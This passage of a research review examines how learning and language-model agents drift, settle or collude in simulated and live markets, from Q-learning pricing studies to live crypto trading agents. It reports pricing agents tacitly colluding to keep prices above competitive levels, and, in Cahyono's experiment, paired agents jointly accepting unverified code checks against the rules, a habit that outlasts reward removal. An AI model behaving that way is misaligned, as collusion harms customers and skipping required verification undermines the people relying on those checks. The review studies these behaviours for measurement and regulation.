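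Shimao then extended the nine markets to twelve rounds to see whether they would settle. A market counted as settled only if *J* and the strength of each model type's response to private clues changed by less than 0.5 per cent in each of the last three rounds. Shimao also repeated the three markets in which half the first group had the larger network. These repeats used the same random shocks in every round, but the simulation recalculated all the prices.

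| Random shocks | Markets | Average change in *J*, rounds 6 to 12 | Markets that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| New in each round | 9 | +0.35% to +0.42% | 0 |
| Same in each round | 3 | +0.17% | 3 |

The changes in *J* were small, and with only three starting points per version, none was distinguishable from zero. The count of zero out of nine makes the markets look less stable than they probably were. Repeating the shocks would not make a market with an *e* of −1.2 settle, because its swings come from the feedback itself. All three repeats settled, so the feedback in those markets was probably weak enough to die down, and most of the continued movement came from new random data. Shimao is more cautious and does not claim that the repeats reached the equilibrium that unlimited data would give.

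Noise does not explain everything. Shimao took three markets after round twelve, held price behaviour fixed, and refitted the models four times on new samples. In all three, the group without a network tended to respond less to its private clues after refitting. Noise alone would more likely have raised some responses and lowered others.

Individual models also changed more than the steady value of *J* suggested. Shimao gave successive versions of each model the same data and compared the orders they would place. Over the last three rounds with new shocks, the holdings chosen with the larger network changed by about 5 per cent of their usual size, compared with 0.4 per cent when the shocks were repeated. A firm that monitored only market-wide statistics would have missed these changes.

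Shimao also looked for the two-step alternation that an *e* of −1 produces. A run counted as alternating if *J* reversed direction at least four times in six rounds and the models were much closer to their state two rounds earlier than to their state one round earlier. None of the twelve runs met both conditions. This is good evidence against a simple alternation in these markets, but six rounds are too few to reveal a longer cycle.

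The design may also help the models settle more easily than models that forecast share prices would. Shimao's investors predict a payout that their trading cannot affect, although it does change the prices they use as inputs. An investor who plans to resell a share must predict a future price, which other investors' models help to determine. This market therefore leaves out the most direct form of the feedback in the one-line case.

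### What convergence means in simulated order books

Other simulated traders learn from profit instead of forecasting errors. *ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) presents an order-book simulator in which several reinforcement-learning agents learn in the same market. The full market includes an informed trader who knows what the asset is worth, a buyer who must acquire 1,000 units within 20 trading rounds, several market makers, and traders who place random orders. The learners trained for 1,000 episodes of 20 rounds using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how far each update can change an agent's behaviour.

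Cheridito and colleagues tested a version without the large buyer. After training the learners, they set the starting price 30 per cent above or below the asset's true value. When the learners could use only simple linear rules, the price moved towards the true value, and with 20 market makers the gap halved in about two to four rounds. When the networks could choose orders and quotes freely, the price did not reliably approach the true value, and the informed trader often drove it to the edge of the permitted range.

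This kind of convergence happens within an episode, while the trained strategies stay fixed. Cheridito and colleagues call the strategies themselves "equilibrium-like" if separate training runs, started from different random seeds, produce similar market statistics and profits. They say that this is not a Nash equilibrium, and that no general theorem guarantees convergence for PPO learners that update independently.

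Their definition requires different runs to agree when training stops, so runs that were all still drifting in the same direction would meet it. Training the agents for another 1,000 episodes and comparing their strategies before and after would test directly whether they had settled. Training lasted 20,000 trading rounds, whereas some of Cliff's buyers were still switching strategies after millions of trades. The learners differ too much for a precise comparison, but the contrast is a reason to run the longer test.

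The results for the full market show that at least some of the trained strategies were not in equilibrium. In one set-up with a visible order book and no penalty for buying slowly, the trained buyer paid an average of 15.3 per cent above the opening price. A buyer who divided the order equally over the 20 rounds would have paid 7.9 per cent above it against the same opponents, so the trained buyer could have gained by changing only its own strategy.

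An agent can also settle on doing nothing, which would look like stability. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, trained market makers on data from 417 markets on Polymarket, an exchange whose contracts pay 0 or 1 depending on whether an event happens. A market maker trained on real orders may learn to stop quoting, because a disproportionate share of its trades are with better-informed traders and staying out guarantees that it neither gains nor loses money.

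Lejmi's agents did not show a positive average result on markets excluded from their training. Lejmi trained each version from one random seed, so nobody knows whether a second run would have produced similar strategies. The simulator replays recorded orders, which makes its trades more realistic than those in a market of invented traders. But the traders who placed those orders cannot react to the new market maker, so the simulator omits much of the loop in which the agents change their own training data.

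### Investors who learn to leave a fund

Agents can shape their training data through what they choose not to try. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem their shares now or stay. An investor who redeems receives 1. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

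[(50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*)] × 2θ

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. The 1.25 reflects the cost of selling assets in a hurry, which falls on those who stay. At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.20 if everyone else stays but only 0.79 if the other 29 redeem. In theory, everyone should redeem when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above about 0.77. In between, either outcome is an equilibrium.

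One set of investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates what each action earns. After each decision, the estimate for the chosen action becomes 90 per cent of the old estimate plus 10 per cent of the latest reward. The investors usually take the action with the higher estimate but sometimes choose at random, less often as training goes on. Anand and colleagues trained them for 500,000 episodes and repeated the training 25 times.

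The other set used a language model, DeepSeek R1. The researchers made a separate request to the model for each investor's decision and ran the experiment three times. These investors did not learn from earlier results, so their strategies could not drift. The comparison is therefore between learning from experience and reasoning about a single decision.

| Version of the game | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
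|---|---|---|
| Known θ, certain payout | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Some redeem and some stay between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| Known θ, possible default | Most redeem until θ is about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default |
| Noisy private signals of θ, certain payout | Redeem too often, with a lasting split between investors | Close to the theoretical prediction |

In the default version, the fund pays 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, before the cost of redemptions. The average payout is the same as before, so a risk-neutral investor should behave the same way. At θ = 0.8, the Q-learning investors at first learned to stay, which is the better choice whatever the others do. Later they drifted back to redeeming, and the faster learners did so sooner.

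This can happen because of how the learning rule updates estimates. When θ = 0.8 and everyone stays, staying earns 1.6 on average. If an investor's estimate is 1.6, five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the 1 that redeeming pays. Each default hits every investor who stayed, so their estimates fall together. An investor who switches to redeeming then learns about staying only through its random choices, which become increasingly rare. If the other 29 redeem too, staying earns only 1.05 on average, and a single default lowers an estimate of 1.05 to below 1. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

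Strategies did not drift when investors had noisy private signals and there was no default; the share who redeemed levelled off and stayed there. Paying investors 0.75 instead of nothing after a default, with the average payout unchanged, lowered the value of θ at which they switched to staying by about 0.2. These investors learned to earn less, unlike Q-learning agents in pricing simulations, which often end up with higher profits than theory predicts.

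Anand and colleagues argue that slower learning only postpones the return to redeeming. But the delay could be very long. If each new reward counted for 1 per cent instead of 10, it would take 47 defaults in a row, or a less extreme run of bad luck over a longer period, to bring the estimate from 1.6 to below 1. In their simulations, the slowest learners were still staying when the 500,000 episodes ended. However, a slow learner would also take longer to leave a fund that had really become worse.

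## Pricing algorithms whose prices rise slowly and stay high

Anand's simulated fund investors learned to earn less through Q-learning, but sellers using the same method can learn to earn more. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds, they can learn to charge well above the competitive price, although nobody tells them to and they can't communicate.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed this in a simulated market with two sellers of similar products. Each unit costs $1 to make. A seller's share of the customers is *e*^((2 − its price)/0.25), divided by 1 plus the sum of that term for both sellers. The 1 represents customers who buy nothing. At the competitive price, about $1.47, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. A monopolist owning both sellers would charge about $1.92. With 100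 potential customers, the formula gives these profits per round:

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

A seller that cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.66 gains $7 in that round. If its rival responded by charging $1.47 forever, the seller would lose about $12 in every later round. It would do better not to cut if it values a dollar in the next round at more than about 40 cents today, and the simulations use a value of 95 cents.

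### How sellers learn to punish a price cut

Each seller keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *p*) of the total future profit from charging price *p* in situation *s*, where the situation is the pair of prices from the last round. After each round it updates one estimate:

new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × [profit + δ × highest *Q* in the next situation]

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and δ is the 0.95 just mentioned. Because the estimates depend on the most recent prices, a seller can learn to charge less after its rival has undercut it than after a round without undercutting.

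If both sellers stay at $1.92, each can expect 34/(1 − 0.95) = $680 in total. Cutting to $1.66 is worth 41 + 0.95*V*, where *V* is the value of the situation that follows. That is less than $680 whenever *V* is below about $673, so the cut is a mistake if the rival's reaction reduces the seller's future profit by more than about $7.

The seller discovers this only by trying. Suppose it estimates that a cut is worth $700, but the rival has begun to retaliate and *V* is now $640. With α at 0.15, one cut lowers the estimate to $692, and it takes four cuts to bring it below $680. Calvano and colleagues allowed 15 prices, which makes 225 situations and 3,375 estimates, and each round updates only one of them. The rival is also learning, so *V* keeps changing.

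Like the fund investors, the sellers choose at random less and less often, with probability *e*^(−β*t*) in round *t*. When β is 4 millionths, they choose about two-thirds of their prices at random after 100,000 rounds, but only about 2 per cent after a million. An early test of such a seller would therefore record mostly random prices.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. They counted a session as converged when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions converged, after 850,000 rounds on average in the middle of the range. A shop that changes its prices hourly would take 97 years to reach that many rounds, and one that changes them every minute would take about 19 months. The sellers ended up with 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopolist could have made.

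High prices alone don't show that sellers punish price cuts, so Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round after learning had finished. When both had been charging $1.78, the other seller typically dropped to about $1.54 in the next round, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small cut, both sellers charged less than the cut price in the next round, which is hard to explain if prices were simply returning to their old level.

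Removing the conditions for punishment also removed most of the effect. When the sellers valued a dollar in the next round at only 35 cents, they kept 16 per cent of the possible extra profit, and rounding on the price grid could account for up to 12 of those 16 percentage points. Sellers with no memory of past prices did little better. Adding competitors reduced the effect less than one might expect, since three sellers still kept 64 per cent of the possible extra profit and four kept 56 per cent. Random entry and exit by another firm was the most disruptive change, but the sellers still stayed well above the competitive level.

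### Slow learning and the exploration schedule

One objection is that no firm would wait this long. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, list the long and costly training and the risk of exploitation by competitors as barriers to adoption. Calvano and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose slow learners to see what such sellers eventually learn, and that prices start to rise well before the session converges.

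A firm could also train its algorithm in a simulation and then deploy it, but each seller's strategy fits the rival it trained with. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which Q-learning sellers stopped colluding when paired with a seller they had not trained with. Training in advance therefore saves time only if the real rival behaves like the simulated one.

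Other critics doubt that the high prices are collusion at all. A seller may charge a high price simply because it has stopped testing lower ones, and so miss an opportunity that a better algorithm would take. In 2021, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes raised the question of how algorithms explore. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that those algorithms explored mechanically, and that sellers who explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. In defending the original result, they also concede that the outcome depends on a design choice that a firm might make without thinking about competition.

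Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, show how much the choice of algorithm matters. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. They ran each pair ten times, for 10 million rounds per run. One of the algorithms, UCB, favours prices that have earned well so far and adds a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Two UCB sellers stayed near the highest permitted price. They also had more to gain by changing their prices than the sellers in any other pairing, which suggests that a failure to learn, rather than a threat of punishment, kept prices high.

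Most other pairings ended near the competitive price, but slowly. Pairs that learned only from their own results took a median of 600,000 rounds. An early test of these sellers would have found high prices that later disappeared, the opposite of the error one would make with Calvano's sellers. The two results are compatible because several of Bichler's algorithms respond only to their own profit, so they can't react specifically to a rival's price cut, and a small cut wins far more customers when the products are identical.

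### Petrol stations and other field evidence

Simulated rounds don't convert into months, so evidence from real markets would help. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), which found that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This is hard to explain if the software only helps a station judge demand, because then the first station to install it should also have benefited.

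A station that tested its new software for a month, while a nearby competitor still set prices by hand, would have had little chance of detecting the problem. The software might have performed as promised, but the rise in margins depended on what neighbouring stations installed later, which a test of one station's software can't include.

The finding doesn't establish that the algorithms drifted. Station owners chose to install the software, so the change in the strategy mix was partly deliberate. Software with fixed rules could also raise margins by matching every price cut within minutes, so that nobody gains by cutting. In that case margins should rise soon after the last station adopts the software, but they should take longer to rise if sellers have to learn by trial and error. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so the mechanism is hard to check directly.

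Evidence from other industries is broader but less informative about competition between algorithms. Fish and colleagues cite work by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026) in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Those firms may have differed from the others in many ways, and either better forecasts or weaker competition could explain the faster growth.

### Language models reach high prices much sooner

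Fish and colleagues used almost the same market but replaced the Q-learning sellers with GPT-4. Each seller saw up to 100 rounds of history, including its rival's prices, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The model's weights stayed fixed, so only the history and the notes could change its behaviour. Fish and colleagues told the sellers to pursue long-run profit and never mentioned collusion.

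Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. Prices in the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level under both sets, but they were higher when the instructions repeated that profit was important than when they stated that a lower price usually increases sales. The researchers report that the main result also holds for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

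They also tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They went back to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of about 4 cents on a product that costs $1. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The notes therefore affect prices, but 4 cents is only about 5 per cent of the monopolist's markup, so this fear can't be the whole explanation.

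The sellers also reacted mildly to each other. Under the profit-focused instructions, a 10-cent cut by the rival was associated with a drop of about 1 cent in the seller's own price in the next round. This is much weaker than the retaliation Calvano and colleagues provoked by forcing a price cut, although Fish and colleagues measured responses to ordinary price movements.

(The behaviour isn't limited to price-setting. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model firms that choose how much to produce divide up the market between them.)

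Real competitors are rarely identical, so Keppo and colleagues tested whether prices stay high when the sellers differ. They ran each combination of sellers 10 times for up to 1,000 rounds, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and repeated four of the combinations five times each with GPT-5-mini. The table gives average prices relative to the two-seller competitive price of $1.47.

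| Sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | +22% | +57% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one does not | +7% | +42% |
| One large model, one small | +21% | – |
| Three patient | +36% | – |
| Four patient | +11% | – |
| Five patient | +3% | – |
| DeepSeek and a trained Q-learner that no longer learns | +2% | – |
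| DeepSeek and a Q-learner that keeps learning | +8% | – |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, and differences between sellers in patience or information lowered prices with both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. But GPT-5-mini sellers that differed in these ways still charged 36 to 42 per cent above the competitive price, a larger markup than that of two identical DeepSeek sellers. A difference in model size had little effect, except that the sellers took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195.

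The results for larger groups probably overstate the benefit of competition, because the competitive price falls as sellers join. The same demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five sellers, so their price of $1.51 is about 15 per cent above the competitive level rather than 3 per cent. For groups that never converged on a single price, such as the five sellers and the pairs with a Q-learner, the figures also use the lowest price charged in the final round, so the average was higher.

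An instruction to avoid collusion led two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to charge about $1.04, barely above cost and far below what a seller acting alone would choose. Two short-sighted sellers charged about the same without the instruction. The model may have taken both prompts as a reason to charge very little, rather than learning to compete.

### Settling at high prices and never settling

Keppo's runs ended as soon as the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, so they don't show whether the prices would have stayed that close for longer. Thirty of Cliff's traders kept a stable pattern for nine simulated days before it broke up, and a similar stopping rule would have recorded them as settled. Fish and colleagues always ran the full 300 rounds, but they too leave longer periods to later research.

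Q-learning sellers that have finished learning are a simpler problem. Their prices are bad for customers, but their strategies have stopped changing. An early test fails because the sellers are still learning, while a test after a million rounds would give a result that holds as long as the rival and the market stay the same. Waiting longer solves the problem, provided that the testers have time and customers can afford the prices in the meantime.

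Waiting doesn't help if the prices never settle. In some of the markets that Bichler and colleagues studied, one language-model seller posted a high price and the other learned to charge slightly less. The first then briefly lowered its price to win back customers, or returned to the highest permitted price, and the pattern repeated. Both sellers' prices stayed above cost, but a test in any one round would have shown only one phase of the pattern. Measuring how expensive such a market is for customers would require averaging prices over many rounds.

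Prices can also cycle when sellers' strategies are fixed, as in Kang's example of two sellers who take turns running promotions. About a third of Calvano's sessions in the representative setting ended in such cycles, most of them between two pairs of prices.

Small differences in how a firm uses a language model can determine which of these outcomes occurs. Bichler and colleagues found that sellers who saw the full price history and chose a new price every round kept prices high when they faced each other. When sellers instead received summaries and, every 25 rounds, set a range of prices with a probability for each, competition brought their prices down. A firm that keeps the same model and stated goal might therefore end up with different prices just by changing the format of the history.

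### What remains after the cause has gone

A regulator that finds two sellers keeping prices high might make one of them change its software, or remove whatever reward led to the high prices. Whether prices then fall depends on what has been keeping them high. Cahyono tried to separate the possible causes, though the main experiment does not involve prices.

In that experiment, two language-model agents each check a piece of code and then decide whether to accept the other's result. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, but the log is always too long for the short messages they can send. The agents earn a reward when their verdict on the work is correct, and the work is usually sound, so accepting usually earns the reward. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both accept anyway. Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history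 and continued it under different conditions. Cahyono used 15 saved histories for each of three models, with 1,325 runs in all. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A penalty for each unverified acceptance, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
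| The reward stopped and the agents lost their past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| The reward stopped and a new agent replaced one partner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The reward stopped and both agents lost all their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wiping all the memory always ended the collusion, but removing the reward often did not. Replacing one partner cut collusion to zero because the newcomer refused every time, but the old agent went on accepting in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept as well. Within five episodes, the pair had colluded twice again in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, 13 of the 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs.

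"Collusion" is a strong word for this behaviour. No customer pays more because of it, and Cahyono grants that accepting a summary is a reasonable response to a rule that nobody can follow. The agents hadn't become careless either, since they accepted only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty pieces of work when the complete logs could get through. The habit also depended on the task. When GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code, telling the agents that the reward had stopped cut joint acceptance to 1 episode in 25, though only five pairs took part.

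Cahyono tested whether high prices would persist in the same way in two small market experiments with GPT-6-Luna, but neither gave a usable answer. In the first, two sellers worked under Fish's profit-focused instructions for 30 rounds. In three of five markets, both sellers ended up pricing within a band around the monopoly price. When both stayed, they remained in the band for all 30 of the following rounds, 10 in each market. When a new seller replaced one of them, both sellers were in the band for only 9 of 30 rounds. But prices left the band by going up, because the new sellers opened near the highest permitted price, so the drop is not good evidence that the replacement broke up the collusion.

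The other experiment was a double auction with five buyers and five sellers. The sellers could chat and were under pressure to raise their margins. After 20 trading hours, only one of five sessions had a price clearly above the competitive level of $90. Cahyono then removed the pressure in some copies of each session and wiped the sellers' memory in others. In every copy, the price stayed the same for the remaining 10 hours. Even sellers with no memory read the public record of trades and matched the prices in it.

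Cahyono warns that this stability isn't evidence of collusion. Each seller had one lot to sell per hour and every lot had a buyer, so no seller could gain by undercutting and nothing pushed prices back towards $90. Any price, high or low, would have persisted. A proper test needs a market where new agents lower prices without help, as Bichler's sellers did when they worked from summaries. An experimenter could give such sellers a record of high prices and see whether those prices last.

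## Language-model agents and people in the same market

Cahyono's agents stopped colluding once they lost all their memory, although their models' weights never changed. A language-model trader's strategy can also drift without any change in weights, because the trader reads past trades, notes and stored lessons before each decision.

### How a lucky trade becomes a lesson

*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested trading agents with a store of this kind. The store starts empty, and each lesson in it consists of a condition, what happened next, and a rule for the future.

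Suppose that an agent buys $1,000 of the cryptocurrency SOL after its price has fallen for three days on thin trading. Overnight, an unrelated piece of good news lifts the price by 6 per cent, and the agent makes $60. It stores this lesson:

- Condition: SOL has fallen for three days on low volume.
- Observation: the price rose 6 per cent the next day.
- Rule: buy SOL after a three-day fall.

The lesson leaves out the news, which was the real cause. Three weeks later SOL falls for three days again, and the agent searches its memory for similar situations. The system ranks the stored lessons by

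score = 0.8 × similarity + 0.2 × 0.5^(age in days/7)

where similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning and equals 1 for a perfect match. If the lucky lesson has a similarity of 0.9, it scores 0.745. A lesson from the day before with a similarity of 0.65 scores only 0.701. Age can never take more than 0.2 off a score, so the lucky lesson would still beat that day-old one after a year.

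The model reads the lesson and buys again after the price falls, perhaps with more money. It might have waited if it had seen the same prices on the first day, when it had no lesson to read. If the agent keeps buying after such falls, its strategy has drifted, and copying only the weights would not reproduce the change.

If the second purchase loses money, the agent may try to store a correction. But to avoid duplicates, the system rejects any new lesson whose similarity to an existing one is 0.9 or more. A correction that describes the same three-day fall but gives the opposite advice could easily be that similar, and the agent would then be left with only the original lesson. The agent has tools to search its memory and add to it, but none to delete from it. Zhao and colleagues do not report a case like this, though the filter did reject 14 of the 55 lessons that one of their agents tried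 to store.

Advice to stay out of the market may last even longer because of the hot stove effect, which kept Anand's investors out of their fund. A trader is slightly better off than those investors because it can still watch the price, but to drop the advice it would have to notice the profit it missed and treat that as a mistake.

If many agents in a shared market stored the same lesson from a lucky result, their buying could make the lesson true, at least for the earliest buyers. This happened with trend-following rules in the Santa Fe artificial stock market.

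### A month of trading with pretend money

Zhao and colleagues ran agents based on five language models on live prices from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Each account started with $10,000 in pretend money. The agents could trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 American shares, and made decisions every four hours. For each model, the researchers compared an account with the memory and one without it. The table gives each account's return over the month and its drawdown, the largest fall in its value from a peak.

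| Model | Lessons stored | Return with memory | Return without | Drawdown with memory | Drawdown without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | +1.99% | +3.45% | 1.51% | 1.41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | +1.78% | −0.12% | 0.13% | 2.70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | +2.14% | +3.46% | 2.36% | 2.42% |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | +0.84% | −2.07% | 1.01% | 4.31% |
| Qwen3-Max | 11 | +0.33% | +6.83% | 1.33% | 2.84% |

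Most of the accounts with memory fell less, but only two of the five earned more. Because each model had only one pair of accounts, luck could explain much of the difference in returns.

The records of individual decisions are more informative, because they show a retrieved lesson and the trade that followed. On 7 and 8 May, the DeepSeek agent twice retrieved a lesson that advised waiting for trading volume to recover before buying, and both times it left $9,330 in cash. The DeepSeek account without memory held several cryptocurrencies over the same days, and by 13 May it was $185 behind the account with memory.

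Qwen's lessons had the opposite effect. When SOL rose by about 10 per cent in a week, the agent without memory bought it and gained. The agent with memory kept retrieving two lessons about managing positions it already held, so it stayed with its existing cryptocurrency and missed the rise. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agents accumulate rules for controlling risk, which protect an account in a flat or falling market but limit its gains in a rising one. This fits the idea that advice to stay out is slow to disappear.

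GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one lesson: to avoid buying leading cryptocurrencies near their recent highs when momentum was already strong. As prices rose, the "recent high" rose with them, so the lesson still applied. In 88 per cent of the analysed decisions, the agent found nothing new worth storing. Its memory had stopped changing, but that alone does not prove that its trading had stopped changing too.

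Some effects of memory appeared to change during the month. Gemini's account with memory finished 1.32 percentage points behind the one without memory, but from 23 April onwards it earned 0.53 points more. The improvement could have come from a growing store of lessons or from a market that happened to favour the positions the account held by then.

Zhao and colleagues also scored how well each agent used its memory. They report that the models' ranking on this score reversed 5 times during the month, while their ranking by return reversed 19 times. The score may look steadier partly because it averages everything since the start, so each new day affects it less. This averaging would also hide a late change of strategy.

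*LIVEMACE* therefore tracked the growth and use of each memory over time, as well as final profit, and traced some trades to particular lessons. It did not test an early and a late version of the same agent in the same situation, which would have measured how much the agent's strategy had changed.

None of these trades moved the prices that other traders saw. Paper trading in a live market tests how an agent responds to change, but it cannot detect co-adaptation because the market cannot respond to the agent.

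### A shop among scripted competitors

In a simulated market, the other sellers can at least react. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, put one language-model agent in charge of an online shop for 30 simulated days, with $80,000 to start and 60 scripted sellers as competitors. The agent chooses suppliers, buys stock, sets prices and answers customers. (Pan and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, an earlier test of agents that run a business over a long period, as covering a narrower range of work.)

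The agent's prices affect some of its competitors. One type of seller aims for 95 per cent of the median price, and another charges 2 per cent more than the average of the three cheapest offers. Others add a fixed margin to their costs and ignore other sellers' prices. A new entrant charges 82 per cent of the median until it has received 50 orders, then switches to a price based on its costs.

These sellers react without learning, because their rules for reacting never change. Prices can still move a long way without any strategy drifting. If every seller aimed for 95 per cent of the previous day's median, prices would fall to about a fifth of their starting level in 30 days. The sellers that price from their costs help to prevent such a fall.

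Business Arena resembles Cliff's market with one adaptive seller, except that some of the other sellers respond to what the learner does. They respond by fixed rules, and an agent that learns to exploit those rules might do worse against sellers that changed their rules in response.

The agent can store its strategy in files and programs it writes. On day 19 of one run, an agent based on GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped its old trading program, sold off slow-moving goods, paused its advertising and wrote a new program that set higher minimum prices. Nobody ordered the change, so it counts as drift under the definition used here, and it was a sensible response to a failing plan.

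Pan and colleagues found this recovery by examining a single run. Their main result is each model's final net worth, averaged over ten runs. Across the 15 models, it ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also measured skills such as pricing and customer service, and traced profits and losses to individual decisions. They did not measure how often or how far agents changed strategy, which can't be inferred from final net worth because an agent that kept one plan could end with the same amount as an agent that went through several.

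### A market of 3,505 agents with real money

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest live run, in which 3,505 language-model agents traded 12 tokens against one another for 21 days on a public blockchain with their owners' money. Every agent used the same Qwen model, and the researchers kept the model version, prompt template and trading software fixed throughout. The software called the model 7.5 million times.

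About every five minutes, each agent could buy, sell or do nothing. Its prompt contained current prices, its holdings, its owner's instructions and a list of its recent decisions with short reasons. The agents could not send each other messages, but their trades changed the prices and volumes that other agents saw. They could therefore adapt to one another, which was not possible in *LIVEMACE*.

Tests before the launch showed how much an agent's behaviour depends on the text it reads. The researchers moved a sentence about the 2.3 per cent trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, keeping the wording, the model and the market the same. The share of the agents' written reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3 to 74 per cent.

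The agents also learned from their own records in unintended ways. Some treated the time since their last trade as a reason to trade again, and a run of similar decisions could become a self-reinforcing pattern. Others invented rules and cited them when they sold. Barton and colleagues warn that an agent can repeatedly pay fees while its memory reinforces a false rule.

To stop this, they told the model that earlier decisions were context and not precedent. They also removed legal-sounding wording and banned invented rules and thresholds. The share of sales in which the model cited an invented rule fell from 57 to 3 per cent. Because they made these changes together, the drop does not show how much of the problem came from memory.

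They also decided against an open-ended memory that retrieves old text by similarity of meaning, because conditions and instructions kept changing and, in their experience, such text often led the model to make things up. A short list of recent decisions probably limits drift, because an old lesson disappears unless the agent keeps repeating it, whereas Zhao's lucky lesson could return after a year.

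During the live run, many agents often traded the same token at about the same time. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. Each purchase raised the volume and momentum that other agents saw next. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes.

These episodes don't demonstrate strategy drift. An agent with an unchanging rule to buy whatever is rising would also join a buying rush, and thousands of copies of it could start one. The shared model and prompt probably made the crowds larger, as Barton and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, 93 per cent of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it. The agents' different holdings and instructions were enough to make one model trade on both sides.

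The study measured crowding, obedience to the owners' settings and profit, but not whether each agent's strategy changed over the 21 days. Comparing all the agents' trades in the first and third weeks would not reliably show this, because owners could change their instructions and the market changed as the organisers periodically eliminated the smallest token. Many agents also ran for only part of the time. Agents averaged about 2,100 calls to the model, while those that ran continuously made more than 6,000.

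The researchers could use their records to run a test similar to the one that compared a market maker's January and June agents. They saved the full prompt behind each decision and had already replayed 3,000 market situations before the launch. For agents whose owners never changed the settings, they could replay the same market situation with the agent's memory from day 2 and then from day 20.

Owners were also learning and could rewrite their agents' instructions after seeing the results, so some changes in the strategy mix would have come from people. Owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, finished in profit 4.2 times as often as those who only asked the agent to pick winners. Barton and colleagues did not assign the instructions at random, so better traders may simply have written more specific ones.

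### People who undercut the algorithms

Other people set prices themselves and compete directly with software. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) review three laboratory studies of such competition. Normann and Sternberg (2022) and Werner (2024) found that prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. Schauer and Schnurr (2023) found that prices in mixed markets could fall below those in all-human markets, because people and algorithms had trouble coordinating.

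These results are compatible if one algorithm disrupts an understanding among people but several algorithms can establish their own. Price levels alone cannot confirm this because they don't show whether the people, the algorithms or both changed their strategies.

Collina and colleagues model what happens when one seller replaces its pricing software with a person. Their market has *N* sellers with no costs and prices between 0 and 1. The seller with the lowest price gets all the customers, or shares them if there is a tie. At first, all the sellers use software and are at a Nash equilibrium, which may have high prices if the software's strategies punish price cuts.

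The model treats the person as a learner whose regret per round shrinks to zero in the long run. If the software sellers all charged 1, each earned 1/*N* a round, and a limit on later prices follows in three steps:

1. The person cannot earn more than 1/*N* after taking over. Otherwise the seller could have gained by switching earlier, and the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.
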